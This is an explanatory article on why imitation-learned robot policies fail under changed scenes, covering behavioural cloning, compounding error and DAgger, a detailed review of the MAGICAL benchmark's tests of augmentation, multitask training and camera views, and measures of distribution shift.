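# Data augmentation, multitask training and alternative camera views as remedies for brittleness in imitation learning

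## Imitation learning and why its policies are brittle

Imitation learning trains a robot, or a program in a game or simulator, to do a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. A person steers the robot through the task a few times, and a learning algorithm fits a controller to the recordings, so nobody has to program the movements or invent a numerical score for success. Pomerleau applied the idea to driving in 1988, and most of the large neural networks that now control robot arms learn this way. These controllers are often brittle, meaning they fail when the scene differs from the one in the examples. Engineers commonly respond by altering the training data, training on many tasks at once, or changing what the camera sees.

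Suppose a person uses a keyboard to drive a small simulated robot with a gripper across a flat, square workspace, pushing a red block from the bottom right corner to the top left ten times. After training on these demonstrations, the robot can do the task unaided, but it may do worse if the block is yellow or starts slightly to one side. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested a nearly identical case in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*. A plainly trained controller scored 0.96 out of 1 in the original scene, 0.80 when the block's colour varied at random, and 0.77 when the robot and block started up to 5% out of place. They also note that 14-month-old infants copy what an adult does with an object even when the object's colour and shape change.

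### Behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a recording of one run that pairs each observation, here a camera image, with the action the person took at that moment. In the block-pushing task, a run lasts 80 steps, or ten seconds, and each action is one of 18 combinations of driving, turning and gripping. Ten demonstrations therefore supply at most 800 pairs of observation and action. The policy is the function the robot learns from these pairs. It takes an observation and returns a probability for each possible action.

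Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations. It puts all the pairs in one pile, ignores which run they came from, and treats the job as ordinary supervised learning: given this image, predict what the demonstrator did. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the following loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = − mean of log π_θ(a | o), over all pairs (o, a) in the demonstrations

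Here π_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action a after observation o. The loss for a pair is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Today's large robot policies use the same objective. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly all of these policies predict a short sequence of upcoming actions, called an "action chunk", while the basic version predicts one action.

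The average in the loss covers only observations in the demonstrations. Suppose one policy steers towards the block, and another steers towards anything red. On ten recordings with a red block, the two choose the same actions and have the same loss, so training does not favour the first. Redness is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the action in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Testing the network with a yellow block would show which policy it has learned.

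A second family of methods trains the policy against another network. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, in which a discriminator network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the policy learns by trial and error to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The policy acts in the environment during training, so unlike a cloned policy, it is trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. But this training takes place in the demonstrator's scene, and a discriminator trained only on red blocks doesn't help the policy learn to handle yellow ones.

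### When the world differs from the data

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. Its effect is usually measured by the generalisation gap, which *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines as the success rate in the training environments minus the success rate after a shift. The paper reports tests on a real one-armed mobile robot whose policy was trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations. When asked to pick up named objects from a cabinet top, the robot succeeded 91.7% of the time in familiar conditions. Covering the cabinet top with patterned paper cut success to 52.8%, a gap of 38.9 percentage points. Turning the robot's head, which also turned the camera, cut it to 45.8%, a gap of 45.9 points. These figures are rough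 because each altered condition was tested only a dozen times, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They occurred despite the large number of demonstrations, in all of which the robot's head had held the same pose.

The gap can also be defined using the loss, as in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025), which takes the expected loss over every situation the policy might face and subtracts the average loss on the training data. This definition suits mathematical work but can mislead about a robot's performance, because predicting the next action slightly worse may do no harm, or may make the gripper close a centimetre short of the can every time. Success rates are a safer guide, so from here on "generalisation gap" refers to the gap in success rates.

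Many standard tests cannot reveal either kind of gap. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) observe in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* that the most widely used benchmarks, including Atari games, evaluate an agent under the same conditions in which it trained. A policy that relied on memorisation would therefore score very well on them.

In the block-pushing scene, putting a yellow block in the old spot changes only the image, so the old movements are still right (an appearance shift). Putting the block in a new place calls for new movements (a behaviour shift). The right movements then depend on what the demonstrator was trying to bring about (the demonstrator's intent), which accurate copying alone can't determine. Toyer and colleagues never place the block at an arbitrary position in this task, because the demonstrations would then be ambiguous. Ten pushes from bottom right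 to top left fit "take the block to the top left corner" and "take the block to the opposite side" equally well, but a block that starts at bottom left would end up in a different place under each instruction.

### When the policy's own errors carry it away

A policy can also fail in the same scene where it was trained. Suppose the robot turns a few degrees too far and the block slips off the side of the gripper. The demonstrator never let that happen, so no recording shows what to do next. The policy's next action will probably be a bad one and leave the robot in a situation even less like those in the recordings, a problem researchers call compounding error.

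*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how badly an imitation-learned policy can perform. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and ε is the chance per step that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, measured on situations the demonstrator visited. The policy's total cost can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε, a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work. The T is squared because the policy has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and in the worst case a mistake ruins every remaining step, of which there may be nearly T.

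With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, T²ε is 10,000 × 0.001, or 10. A policy that errs once in a thousand predictions on the demonstrator's images could therefore get 10 of the 100 steps wrong when it runs by itself. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number of wrong steps would be 100 × 0.001, or 0.1.

The lower figure is within reach if the demonstrator corrects the learner in the situations where the learner actually ends up. The procedure that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), does this in a loop:

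1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the demonstrator supply the right action for each of them.
4. Add these pairs to the data, retrain, and repeat.

The extra cost is now at most uTε, which grows linearly with the task's length. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Where cost simply counts disagreements with the demonstrator, u is at most 1, which gives the 0.1. Where a wrong action can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε is now the error rate in the messier situations the learner itself gets into, where 0.001 is harder to achieve.

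The same paper shows the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track with no barriers, training on more laps from a human expert did not reduce the cloned policy's falls, because the expert's laps were all alike and none showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

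The quadratic bound is a worst case, and actual policies can do much better. With the numbers above, even an example built to show quadratic growth, which Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen, gives about 4.7 mistakes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss given earlier can avoid quadratic growth. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only linearly with task length, provided that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent that behaviour. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with task length. The network's ability to represent the behaviour seems to matter a great deal. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports cloning errors that do grow strongly with task length, and suggests that the main cause is a policy that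 cannot represent the demonstrator, more than a shortage of data.

A robot arm's actions are continuous quantities such as velocities, which no policy reproduces exactly. The chance that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's is therefore practically 1, which makes the quadratic bound uninformative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the error instead. It shows that for smooth policies without elaborate randomness, the error in use can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof does not cover policies that execute chunks of actions, which did better in the paper's simulations.

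Researchers still disagree about how much compounding error matters in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why robots do better when they carry out several predicted actions before using a new camera image. Many researchers explain this improvement by compounding error. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, however, measures against compounding error made much less difference than the type of demonstrator did. A policy that receives only the last one or two frames has difficulty copying demonstrators who act from memory.

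Compounding multiplies the errors that an unfamiliar scene causes. A yellow block may raise the policy's error rate per step from 0.001 to 0.01. If errors did not compound, that would mean one wrong step in a hundred, but with compounding the bound on wrong steps rises from 10 to 100, which is every step of the run. DAgger does not remove the original cause, because corrections from a scene with a red block include no yellow blocks.

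### Three remedies and what each assumes

The common remedies mostly address changes in the scene, and each makes an assumption about the task. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as the same image with the colours shifted. It assumes that the demonstrated action is still correct for the altered copy, or that someone can compute the new one. Multitask training trains one network, or a shared part of it, on demonstrations of several tasks. It assumes that the tasks share structure, so that what the network learns about blocks from sorting them also helps with pushing them. Changing the camera view often means replacing an allocentric view, fixed to the room, with an egocentric one that moves with the robot. This assumes that a better viewpoint removes variation that does not matter to the task. For example, a block straight ahead of a robot-mounted camera looks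 much the same wherever the robot and block are on the table.

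## The MAGICAL experiment, which tested all three remedies

The task of pushing a block into the opposite corner comes from MAGICAL, a benchmark that Toyer and colleagues built to measure how well a policy works in scenes that differ from its demonstrations. They used it to test data augmentation, multitask training and a different camera view on the same eight tasks. They concluded that such methods sometimes help with small changes in the scene but fail on extreme ones. The 2020 experiment used tiny networks and datasets by the standards of current robot policies, so how much weight the conclusion deserves depends on the details of the experiment.

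### The tasks and the altered scenes

The robot has a gripper and drives around a square, two-dimensional workspace containing blocks and goal regions. The blocks are squares, pentagons, stars or circles, each in one of four colours. The goal regions are coloured rectangles that the robot can drive over but can't move. All eight tasks use these parts.

| Task | What the robot must do | Length | Score |
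|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push one block from the bottom right corner to the top left | 10 s | 1 if the block ends near the corner, falling to 0 with distance |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 5 s | 1 or 0 |
| MatchRegions | Push every block of the region's colour into the region, and no others | 15 s | Share of the right blocks that are inside, times the share of blocks inside that are right |
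| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line, anywhere | 22.5 s | 1 for a full line, 0.5 if one block is out of line, otherwise 0 |
| FindDupe | Find a copy of the block in the region and push it in too | 12.5 s | 1 for success, less if wrong blocks also go in |
| FixColour | Push out the one block whose colour differs from its region's | 7.5 s | 1 or 0 |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into groups by colour | 40 s | 0 until half the blocks are in place, then rising to 1 |
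| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into groups by shape | 40 s | As for ClusterColour |

A robot that never moves scores 0 and a perfect demonstrator scores 1. All runs of a task have the same length, because ending a run on success would reveal something about the goal.

Every demonstration of a task starts from the same arrangement of robot and objects. Toyer and colleagues chose arrangements that would let a person work out the goal after watching a few runs. They tested the trained policies in this original setting, called Demo, and in up to seven variants of it:

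- Jitter moves and turns the robot and all objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout puts the robot and objects in random positions and also changes the size of the goal regions.
- Colour reassigns the colours.
- Shape reassigns the shapes of the blocks.
- Dynamics slightly changes friction and the strength of the robot's motors.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, together with their colours, shapes and positions.
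- All combines every change that the task allows.

MoveToCorner has no Layout or CountPlus variant because either could make the goal ambiguous. Shape and CountPlus don't apply to MoveToRegion because it has no blocks.

The Colour variant requires different abilities in different tasks. A new colour is only an appearance shift in MoveToCorner, but in MatchRegions it is a behaviour shift because it changes which blocks belong in the region, even though the layout stays the same.

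### The remedies in this experiment

Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task, using several different strategies. Each training run used 10 of them, drawn at random. They ran each method five times per task with different random seeds, and tested every trained policy 100 times on each variant. The policies were small convolutional networks, a standard type for images. Their input was the last four camera frames, covering about half a second, at 96 × 96 pixels.

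The two main training methods were behavioural cloning and GAIL. For both, the standard version included data augmentation, which altered the training images at random in four ways:

- It shifted the image by up to 5% of its width and height, or 4.8 pixels.
- It rotated the image by up to 5 degrees around its centre.
- It rotated the colours by up to 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) around the colour circle and multiplied the brightness by a factor between 0.99 and 1.01.
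- It added noise from the normal distribution N(0, 0.01) to each colour channel of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Augmentation altered the images without changing the demonstrated action. The four frames of each input received the same shift, rotation and colour change, which preserved the motion between them. In GAIL, only the discriminator trained on altered images, because altering the policy's images as well made training unstable.

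For multitask training, one network learned all eight tasks, with a separate output layer for each. The policy for task i is π_i = g_i ∘ f, where f is the shared layers and g_i is the output layer for that task. Training minimised the sum of the eight tasks' losses.

The standard camera view was egocentric, with the robot always at the same place in the image and facing the same way. This view often cuts off part of the workspace. The alternative was an allocentric view, which shows the whole workspace. The guide to the benchmark's software, *Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms (MAGICAL)* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020), also describes a combined input of three egocentric frames and one allocentric frame, but the experiment compared only the egocentric and allocentric views on their own.

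The standard method included augmentation and the egocentric view, so the experiment measured their effects by removing them one at a time. It added multitask training to the standard method.

### Average scores

The table gives the scores that Toyer and colleagues report, averaged over all tasks that have each variant. Demo, Jitter and Colour each have eight tasks, and Layout and Shape each have seven.

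| Method | Demo | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, standard | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Cloning, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Cloning, colour and noise augmentation only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Cloning, multitask | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Cloning, allocentric view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
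| GAIL, standard | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, multitask | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, allocentric view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

No version scored above 0.22 on Layout, whatever it did in the original scene. Below that ceiling, the three remedies had quite different effects.

### Augmentation helped with small displacements

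With cloning, augmentation raised the Jitter score from 0.37 to 0.56. Part of that gain came from better performance overall, since the Demo score rose from 0.55 to 0.64. But the drop from Demo to Jitter also shrank, from 0.18 to 0.08, so the policies became less sensitive to small displacements.

Augmentation did not reduce the drop in performance caused by large displacements. On the seven tasks with a Layout variant, the average drop from Demo to Layout was 0.37 without augmentation and 0.45 with it. Augmentation did not harm performance on Layout, but it improved performance more in the original scene than in the rearranged one.

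FindDupe shows the contrast most clearly. Without augmentation, the cloned policy scored 0.94 in the original scene, 0.38 on Jitter and 0.06 on Layout. With augmentation, it scored 0.89, 0.76 and 0.04. Jitter moves objects by up to 5% and augmentation shifts the image by up to 5%, so the altered training images were fairly similar to the Jitter test, while nothing in training resembled Layout. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, later found the same difference between Jitter and Layout on MatchRegions with only five demonstrations.

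Surprisingly, colour and noise augmentation alone did not improve cloning's score on the Colour variant, which was 0.33 with or without it. The colour changes were probably too small to help. A rotation of 8.6 degrees around the colour circle makes a red block a slightly different red, but the test blocks could be yellow, green or blue.

Adding shifts and rotations raised the Colour score to 0.39, which is odd because they don't change colours. Toyer and colleagues speculate that the shifts and rotations encouraged the network to detect edges and corners without relying on a single colour channel. In MoveToCorner, full augmentation raised the cloned policy's Colour score from 0.80 to 0.96, which nearly solved the yellow-block problem, but in MoveToRegion it lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.60.

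### The egocentric view helped with position and sometimes hurt with colour

Switching from the egocentric to the allocentric view cut the average Layout score from 0.14 to 0.04 with cloning and from 0.22 to 0.03 with GAIL. With cloning, the Layout score fell in all seven tasks. But the switch raised the average Colour score by 0.03 with cloning and 0.12 with GAIL.

The difference is largest in MoveToRegion, where the robot only has to drive into a coloured rectangle. These are the GAIL scores:

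| View | Demo | Jitter | Layout | Colour | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Allocentric | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Toyer and colleagues observed that egocentric policies tended to turn on the spot until the region was centred in the picture, then drive forward. This works almost wherever the region is, but the robot has to recognise the region first, and it apparently often failed to when the colour was new. Allocentric policies often spun in place or got stuck in a corner when the region was somewhere new.

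In the Colour variant, the region changes colour but stays in place, so the allocentric policy's score of 0.95 is not evidence that it can recognise regions. A policy that had memorised the route and ignored the region would score close to 1 on Colour and close to 0 on Layout, which is roughly what happened. In All, where position and colour both change, the egocentric policy scores 0.29 and the allocentric policy 0.10. The egocentric score is close to 0.71 × 0.40, or 0.28, the result expected if new positions and new colours caused failures independently.

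With cloning, the egocentric view again did better on Layout in this task (0.48 against 0.09) and slightly better on Colour (0.60 against 0.56), so it does not always make a policy more sensitive to colour.

The MoveToRegion result also limits the paper's general conclusion. In their abstract, Toyer and colleagues write that standard methods create "narrow perceptual invariances" but are not sufficient for settings that require substantially different behaviour. Driving to a randomly placed region requires different behaviour from driving to the demonstrated one, yet the egocentric policy succeeded 71% of the time after demonstrations with the region in only one position. MoveToRegion is the simplest of the eight tasks, and no other task came close to this Layout score, but the change of view alone accounted for most of the improvement.

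### Multitask training gave mixed results, perhaps for lack of training

Multitask cloning did slightly worse than single-task cloning in the original scenes and on Jitter, equally well on Layout, and clearly worse on Colour (0.30 against 0.39). FixColour was the main exception, with the Demo score rising from 0.62 to 0.76 and the Jitter score from 0.45 to 0.61. In some tasks the Colour score fell much further than average, from 0.60 to 0.31 in FindDupe and from 0.96 to 0.73 in MoveToCorner, where plain cloning without augmentation scored 0.80. The multitask network did worse on Colour even though it had seen more colours than any single-task network. Toyer and colleagues suspect that it used colour to tell the tasks apart.

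Multitask GAIL did much worse, with a Demo score of 0.37 against 0.72. Most of the numbers in that row are hard to interpret, because a policy that never learned a task in its original scene is a poor test of generalisation.

The amount of training may explain much of this. Toyer and colleagues used the same batch size and other settings for eight tasks as for one, and divided each batch evenly among the tasks. A cloning run used 20,000 batches of 32 examples, or 640,000 examples, so each task in a multitask run got 80,000. A GAIL run included a million steps in the simulator, so each task got about 125,000.

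Preliminary results in the authors' reply to their reviewers, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, suggest that GAIL needed more than that for certain tasks. With 500,000 steps on a single task, GAIL scored 1.00 on both MoveToRegion and FixColour but only 0.43 on MoveToCorner. With a million steps, it scored 0.99 on MoveToCorner. Multitask GAIL shows the same pattern, scoring 1.00 on MoveToRegion, 0.99 on FixColour and 0.31 on MoveToCorner. It seems to have learned the tasks that need little training and failed at one that needs a lot.

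This explanation fits cloning less well. Multitask cloning lost only 0.05 in the original scenes but 0.09 on Colour, and in MoveToCorner and FindDupe it did worse on Colour with almost no loss in the original scenes. Learning the tasks together probably did make those policies more dependent on colour.

### How the policies failed

In FixColour, policies drove a similar forward arc wherever the robot started. In MoveToCorner and FindDupe, they sometimes drove to one side of the block when its position had changed slightly. These policies had learned a movement that depended too little on the block's position. When an object had a new colour, policies often froze or set off in the wrong direction.

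New shapes caused much less trouble than new colours, which surprised Toyer and colleagues. In most tasks where shape was irrelevant, the robot reached and pushed unfamiliar blocks without difficulty. In the two clustering tasks, scores fell almost to zero when the change altered which blocks belonged together, although every block started in its usual place. On ClusterColour, the cloned policy scored 0.16 in the original scene and 0.17 with new shapes, but 0.01 with new colours. On ClusterShape, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.01 with new shapes.

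The ClusterShape score collapsed with new shapes, but it also fell to 0.06 when only the colours changed. The policy should have ignored colour, which, unlike shape, is irrelevant to the task.

The Colour column in the table of averages mixes these two kinds of failure. On MoveToCorner, MoveToRegion, MakeLine and ClusterShape, where colour is irrelevant, the standard cloned policy's average fell from 0.68 in the original scene to 0.49 with new colours. On the four tasks where colour determines what to do, it fell from 0.61 to 0.31. Even 0.31 may overstate the policies' ability, because a robot that always pushes the same block will sometimes push the right one by luck.

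### Were the scores on rearranged scenes really near zero?

Toyer and colleagues write that Layout, CountPlus and All gave "near-zero scores" in every task except MoveToCorner and MoveToRegion. Their own results for individual tasks are less uniform. These are the scores of the two standard methods:

| Task | Cloning, Demo | Cloning, Layout | GAIL, Demo | GAIL, Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToRegion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
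| MatchRegions | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| MakeLine | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| FindDupe | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| FixColour | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ClusterColour | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| ClusterShape | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

"Near zero" is right for the clustering tasks and roughly right for FindDupe, but too strong for FixColour and MakeLine, and for MatchRegions under GAIL. On MakeLine, GAIL kept about 60% of its original score. Both methods scored between 0.13 and 0.20 on the CountPlus and All variants of MakeLine and FixColour. A policy that had not learned the task would not reach these scores by luck, because apprenticeship learning, an older method that failed at nearly everything in the experiment, scored only 0.04 on MakeLine's Layout variant and 0.02 on FixColour's.

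Another caveat is that the clustering scores had little room to fall, because both methods already did poorly on these tasks in the original scene, especially ClusterColour.

MoveToCorner is an exception for a different reason. It has no Layout variant, and even in All the block starts near its usual corner. The cloned policy's score of 0.84 in All therefore shows that it tolerated new colours, shapes and friction, but not that it could handle large changes of position. For the other tasks, CountPlus and All include random positions, so their low scores mostly repeat the Layout result and are not separate evidence that policies can't cope with, for example, a fifth block.

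The policies lost most of their score in almost every task when the scene was rearranged. Excluding MoveToRegion lowers the average Layout score from 0.14 to 0.09 for cloning and from 0.22 to 0.14 for GAIL.

### What the reviewers objected to

Reviewers raised several doubts about the experiment by Toyer and colleagues. One pointed to the huge noise in the average scores. Standard cloning's Jitter score, for instance, is 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and removing augmentation changes the score by less than that standard deviation. In a response published by NeurIPS, Toyer and colleagues replied that most of this spread comes from averaging easy and hard tasks together, and that repeated runs on a single task differ much less.

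The individual results support them. In FindDupe, the Jitter scores with and without augmentation were 0.76 and 0.38, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.06. The difference in FixColour is less clear, with scores of 0.45 and 0.29 and standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.12. But augmentation raised the cloned policy's Jitter score in all eight tasks, which would be very unlikely if it made no difference. Some smaller differences in the table of averages, such as 0.14 against 0.12 on Layout, deserve no weight, because their direction varies from task to task.

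The same reviewer thought that two algorithms were too few and suggested apprenticeship learning and a version of GAIL with a different measure of distance between policy and demonstrator. The paper added both. Apprenticeship learning produced an adequate policy only on the easiest task, and only in some runs. The GAIL variant averaged 0.42 on Demo and 0.14 on Layout, below ordinary GAIL on both. These results make the failure seem less specific to one algorithm, though all the methods learned from the same ten demonstrations in one scene.

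A deeper objection was that the result is unsurprising, because ordinary imitation learning assumes that the test environment matches the training environment. The authors accepted that they were testing something different and adopted the term "robust imitation learning" for it. The objection has some force against the finding that plain cloning fails, but less against the comparison of remedies, because people use augmentation and other views in the hope of relaxing the assumption that the environments match.

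Another reviewer doubted that success on such artificial tasks would carry over to a household robot feeding a pet salamander, an example from the paper's introduction. The reviewer also objected that the authors had designed the tasks to be solvable by existing methods. The authors replied that they had made only the original scenes easy, so that failures in the variants would reflect poor generalisation. For the clustering tasks, even the original scenes turned out to be hard. They also argued that MAGICAL's richer tasks allow more kinds of variation than the usual simulated robot tasks, where the goal is often just to run forward. That defends MAGICAL against other simulated benchmarks but doesn't show that success on it would carry over to a household robot.

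Two reviewers raised their scores after Toyer and colleagues replied. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, the reply settled some major concerns.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The narrowness of the training data is a larger limitation than the noise. All ten demonstrations of a task began from one arrangement, so the policy never saw the demonstrator respond to a block in a different place. Toyer and colleagues didn't test varied starting positions, more demonstrations or stronger augmentation. Their results show that a 5% shift of the image doesn't prepare a policy for a rearranged workspace, but not whether a better-chosen alteration would, or how quickly the Layout score would rise if the demonstrations covered a few different layouts. The networks also learned to process images from these small datasets alone, without the large collections of images and text used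 to train current robot policies.

Toyer (2024) revisits the experiment in the doctoral thesis *Robust Task Specification for Learning Systems* and judges that image augmentation and the change of camera angle helped generalisation most. More elaborate measures, such as building relations between objects into the policy, did not help. Toyer now thinks eight tasks were probably too few for multitask training to show a benefit, and would like a benchmark with hundreds or thousands. The main obstacle to creating one is the work of writing a program for each new task that generates random starting scenes in which the goal is still achievable.

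## What makes a distribution shift small or large

Toyer and colleagues concluded from MAGICAL that standard remedies help only with small changes in the scene. Whether that is true depends on what counts as small. The distance objects moved was enough to distinguish their Jitter variant from Layout. But distance can't measure a change of colour, and turning the camera slightly changes the whole picture without moving anything on the table. There are at least four ways to measure a shift, and they often give different results.

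### Four measures of size

The crudest measure of a shift's size is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the new image and the training images. Suppose a 96 × 96 picture of a wooden table (9,216 pixels) includes a block that covers 10 × 10 pixels. Painting the block yellow changes 100 pixels, about 1% of the picture. Sliding it sideways by its own width changes 200 pixels, the 100 it leaves and the 100 it now covers. Sliding it five times as far also changes 200. A slight turn of the camera changes nearly all 9,216.

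Physical distance, in centimetres or degrees, distinguishes the short slide from the long one, but it is an unreliable guide to how well a policy will do. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to grasp objects on a table, using more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects in varied places. It succeeded about 65% of the time. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut this to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close to the table made almost no difference.

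Coverage, or whether the training data include cases like the new one, can change even when the test scene doesn't. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained a low-cost arm to put a green ball in a basket, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and always tested it with the ball in the same ten places. ACT, a policy that predicts short sequences of actions, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. The extra demonstrations covered the board more densely, though more data also improves a policy in other ways.

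Coverage is hard to judge by eye, because a network may process two similar-looking images quite differently. Majumdar and colleagues estimate it from the policy's own internal representation:

1. Use an image generator to edit ordinary camera images so that they show the change, such as a red table.
2. Feed the edited images to the policy and record the vector that its network computes for each.
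3. Measure how far each vector lies from the nearest vectors for ordinary training images.
4. Flag the images that lie beyond a threshold, which is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged matches the policy's ordinary failure rate.

The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that are not flagged. Across twelve changes, the predicted rates differed from the real ones by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for another. With only about 20 real attempts per change, chance alone could produce errors of roughly that size.

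The remaining measure is whether the right action changes, which is what separates appearance shifts from behaviour shifts.

### Relevant and irrelevant factors

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a formal version of this distinction. They divide everything that shapes an observation into task-relevant factors u, such as the position of the block, and irrelevant factors v, such as the colour of the wall. With o for the observation and a for the right action, their assumption is:

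o = g(u, v) and p(a | o) = p(a | u)

The function g turns the scene into an image. The second equation means that, once u is known, v gives no further information about the right action. A change in v is therefore an appearance shift. A change in u is a behaviour shift if it changes the right action. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on v.

Xing and colleagues trace shortcuts to training data in which factors such as viewpoint and instruction vary together. They trained π0 on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a large policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions and is usually built on a network pretrained on images and text. When the robot received instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C. The training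 data included both that viewpoint and that instruction, but never together, so training data has to cover combinations of factors as well as their individual values.

A policy can also fail when u and v are unrelated in the training data. In the red-block demonstrations, colour never varies, so it can't be correlated with anything, but a policy trained on them may still fail with a yellow block.

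The equations also assume that the image reveals u. Extra friction under a block requires a harder push but doesn't change the first image. MAGICAL's Dynamics variant is a mild example. A policy that receives a single image can't adjust to the friction, though one that receives several frames might detect that the block is moving too slowly.

### Some hard cases

The measures give conflicting answers in these examples:

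| Change | Pixels changed | Distance | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New block colour, when pushing the block to a corner | Few | None | Same |
| New block colour, when sorting by colour | Few | None | Different |
| Camera turned 15 degrees | Nearly all | 15 degrees, but nothing on the table moves | Same |
| Block moved 1 cm | Very few | 1 cm | Slightly different |
| Block moved 30 cm | Few | 30 cm | Different |

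The two colour changes could produce the same pair of images, but colour is part of v in the pushing task and part of u in the sorting task.

Whether moving the camera changes the correct command depends on where the robot's commands are measured from. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) assumes commands measured from the robot's base, so "ten centimetres forward from the base" means the same thing wherever the camera points. It notes that if commands are measured from the camera instead, the correct command changes when the camera turns, although the arm must make the same movement. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) uses camera-based commands because a network that outputs base-frame commands has to work out the camera's position for itself. A camera shift can ruin a policy even when the required motion stays the same. A conventional policy trained from one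 viewpoint succeeded only 6.3% of the time after the camera shifted by 15 degrees.

Moving a block by one centimetre is strictly a behaviour shift, but the old movement may still work if the gripper opens wide enough. Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *DemoGen*, mapped where a policy still worked in a simulated button-pressing task by testing 441 button positions in a 30 × 40 cm area. The policy succeeded roughly in the patches around the demonstrated positions, and these patches shrank with a button four times smaller. Three-dimensional input and pretrained image networks improved results on a harder task, inserting a peg with a tolerance of 1 cm, but neither removed the need for demonstrations across the whole workspace.

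From here on, a shift is extreme if the right action changes by more than the task tolerates and no demonstration shows a similar case. It is small if the old action still works, or if a nearby demonstration shows what to do instead. By this definition, MAGICAL's Layout variant is extreme in most tasks, and so is a new colour in a sorting task, even though nothing moves. The 15-degree camera turn is small, however badly the policy performs under it. Defining size by how far success falls would make the claim about remedies circular, since an extreme shift would then be one on which policies fail.

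### A taxonomy of shifts

Language adds another complication, because an instruction can change while the scene stays the same. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classify each change to it by three tests:

- A change is visual if the robot's initial images differ.
- A change is semantic if the instruction differs.
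- A change is behavioural if an expert would act differently.

A change can pass more than one test, and the possible combinations give seven categories. Gao and colleagues divide these into 22 finer types, which they call axes.

| Category | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | New table colour, new camera angle |
| Semantic | 5 | "Pick up carrot" becomes "pick up object in sink" |
| Behavioural | 2 | A heavier object that looks the same |
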